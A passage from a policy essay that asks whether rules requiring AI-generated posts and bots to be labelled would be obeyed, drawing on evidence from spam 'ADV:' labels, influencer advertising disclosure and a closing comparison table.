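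Hardly any spam carried the "ADV:" label. In April 2003 the staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, published *False Claims in Spam*, an analysis of about 1,000 unsolicited commercial emails. Only about 2% had the label in the subject line. Two-thirds showed signs of falsehood in the sender's name, the subject line or the text, so most of the senders were already breaking more serious rules than the labelling rule.

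The true compliance rate may have been higher than 2%, because some of the emails probably had no connection with a state that required the label, and filters may have deleted some labelled ones before anybody could report them. But even if only a quarter of the emails had needed a label, and all the labels were on those emails, compliance would have been 8%.

Spammers had a financial reason not to label their email, because filters could use the label to delete it. Suppose a sender makes $2,000 from a million unlabelled emails, and filters would remove 80% of them if they were labelled. Labelling would then cost the sender $1,600 per mailing. Leaving the label off carried little risk, because forged addresses and borrowed computers made most spammers hard to find. Senders went on ignoring California's labelling law even after a state appeals court upheld it in *Ferguson v. Friendfinders*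 in 2002, so legal doubt doesn't explain why the law failed.

In the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, Congress overrode most state rules on commercial email, including laws that required "ADV:" in the subject line, and asked the FTC whether to require such a label nationally. In its June 2005 report, *Subject Line Labeling As a Weapon Against Spam*, the FTC advised against it. The FTC found no evidence, in the states or abroad, that labels reduced spam. It expected spammers to ignore the requirement and honest companies to obey it, so filters that looked for the label would catch honest companies' mail and let spam through. Internet providers already had filters that worked without the sender's cooperation.

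Critics of AI labels likewise predict that honest creators will lose likes to those who hide their use of AI. The comparison with email is strongest for automated sales accounts, because a platform or a user could filter out declared bots as easily as labelled email. It is weaker for AI-made pictures, because many people are happy to see them even when they are labelled.

A related email rule was easier to enforce. Since May 2004, unsolicited sexual emails have had to include the words "SEXUALLY-EXPLICIT:" in the subject line. In July 2005 the FTC announced cases against seven companies over emails without the label, and four of them agreed to pay a total of about $1.16 million. The FTC pursued the businesses that the emails advertised, including those that had paid others to send them. An agency could treat the mattress company in the same way, because posts by its fake customers have to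 name the mattress, but it could not do this with a political bot that advertises nothing.

The "ADV:" rule applied to whoever sent the advertisement. Anyone who opened an unlabelled email could see that it was an advertisement and that the label was missing, whereas readers of an unlabelled post can't see whether a machine wrote it. Senders still disobeyed the rule, because recipients could not identify them and had no relationship with them that they could threaten to end.

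### Paid posts by influencers

EU consumer law requires social media influencers to make clear when a post is advertising, and the brands that pay them share the responsibility. This duty is similar to a duty to label AI-generated posts because in both cases the author knows something about the post that readers would want to know and can't easily find out.

In February 2024 the European Commission published the results of a coordinated check of 576 influencers by consumer authorities in 22 EU countries, Norway and Iceland. Of these influencers, 97% posted commercial content, but only 20% systematically disclosed it as advertising.

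The often-quoted "one in five" is therefore correct, but it counts influencers rather than posts. An influencer who labelled nine out of ten paid posts would fall outside the 20%, so the figure does not mean that 80% of paid posts were unlabelled. The sweep also found that 38% of the influencers did not use the labels that platforms provide, such as Instagram's "paid partnership" notice. Some instead used vaguer words, such as "collaboration", or thanked the brand. Inspectors of AI labels could expect similar half-compliance, such as a chatbot that calls itself a "digital assistant".

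The authorities marked 358 of the influencers for further investigation, but a single sweep can't show whether those people began to label their posts afterwards. Ershov, He and Seiler studied a longer period on Twitter in *How Much Influencer Marketing Is Undisclosed?* They analysed more than 100 million posts about brands and estimated that 96% of paid influencer posts did not disclose the payment. That share fell only slightly over time, even though enforcement became stricter.

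Some of that stricter enforcement was mild. In April 2017 the FTC sent more than 90 letters reminding influencers and brands of the rules. In September it sent warnings to 21 of the same influencers and settled its first case against individual influencers, two video-game personalities who had promoted a gambling site without disclosing that they owned it. The settlement ordered them to disclose such connections in future but did not fine them, so an influencer who read about the case could reasonably conclude that a first offence would not lead to a fine.

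The 96% figure is an estimate, because Ershov and colleagues had to infer from the posts which ones were paid. Auditors of AI text have the same problem, since they must identify unlabelled items before counting them. The method could mistake an enthusiastic customer's post for a paid one. If the rate of such mistakes stayed roughly constant, the trend over time is more reliable than the 96% figure.

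Influencers who hide paid endorsements are in some ways the closest match for a hidden bot. Ordinary readers can't see the breach, and a recommendation sells better when it doesn't look like an advertisement. But an influencer is publicly identifiable and has an account worth keeping, and usually a contract and a bank transfer from the brand, while an anonymous operator with disposable accounts has none of these. If named people with something to lose disclose so inconsistently, anonymous operators are unlikely to do better under a rule with similar penalties.

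### How the cases compare

Email senders broke the rules even though the breaches were visible, and influencers did so even though the offenders were known. In both cases, breaking the rules made money. People obeyed weak laws much more readily when they gained little by disobeying, as with voting and seat belts. The students in Siena were an exception, because they gave up money to follow a rule, but they had to decide only once. These five cases can't isolate the effect of any one feature, because several features change together. For comparison, the last row of the table describes an anonymous bot that sells something or campaigns.

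| Case | Who was bound | Could others see a breach? | Did breaking the rule pay? | What people did | Likeness to a hidden bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting duties | Eligible voters | Officials could, from the voting record | Barely; it saved a trip | Unenforced duties raised turnout by about 7.5 to 10 points across countries | Low |
| Public-goods games | Each player | The experimenter could, always or in random audits; players were anonymous | Yes, by a few dollars | An imposed mild fine had no significant effect; a demanding minimum worked at first, then faded | Moderate |
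| Seat-belt laws | Drivers and passengers | Yes, often through the window | No; it risked the offender's life | Use rose by about 11 points under weak enforcement and 22 under stronger enforcement | Low |
| "ADV:" email labels | Senders of unsolicited advertising | Yes, but they could rarely identify the sender | Yes; filters deleted labelled mail | About 2% of sampled spam had the label | High for sales bots |
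| Influencer disclosure | Influencers and the brands that paid them | Rarely; the payment was private | Yes; hidden advertising looks like honest advice | 20% of influencers disclosed systematically | High, except that the person is known |
| Undisclosed bot | The operator, under most bot laws | Rarely, and least of all in short posts | Yes, if the bot depends on passing for human | Nobody has measured it | – |
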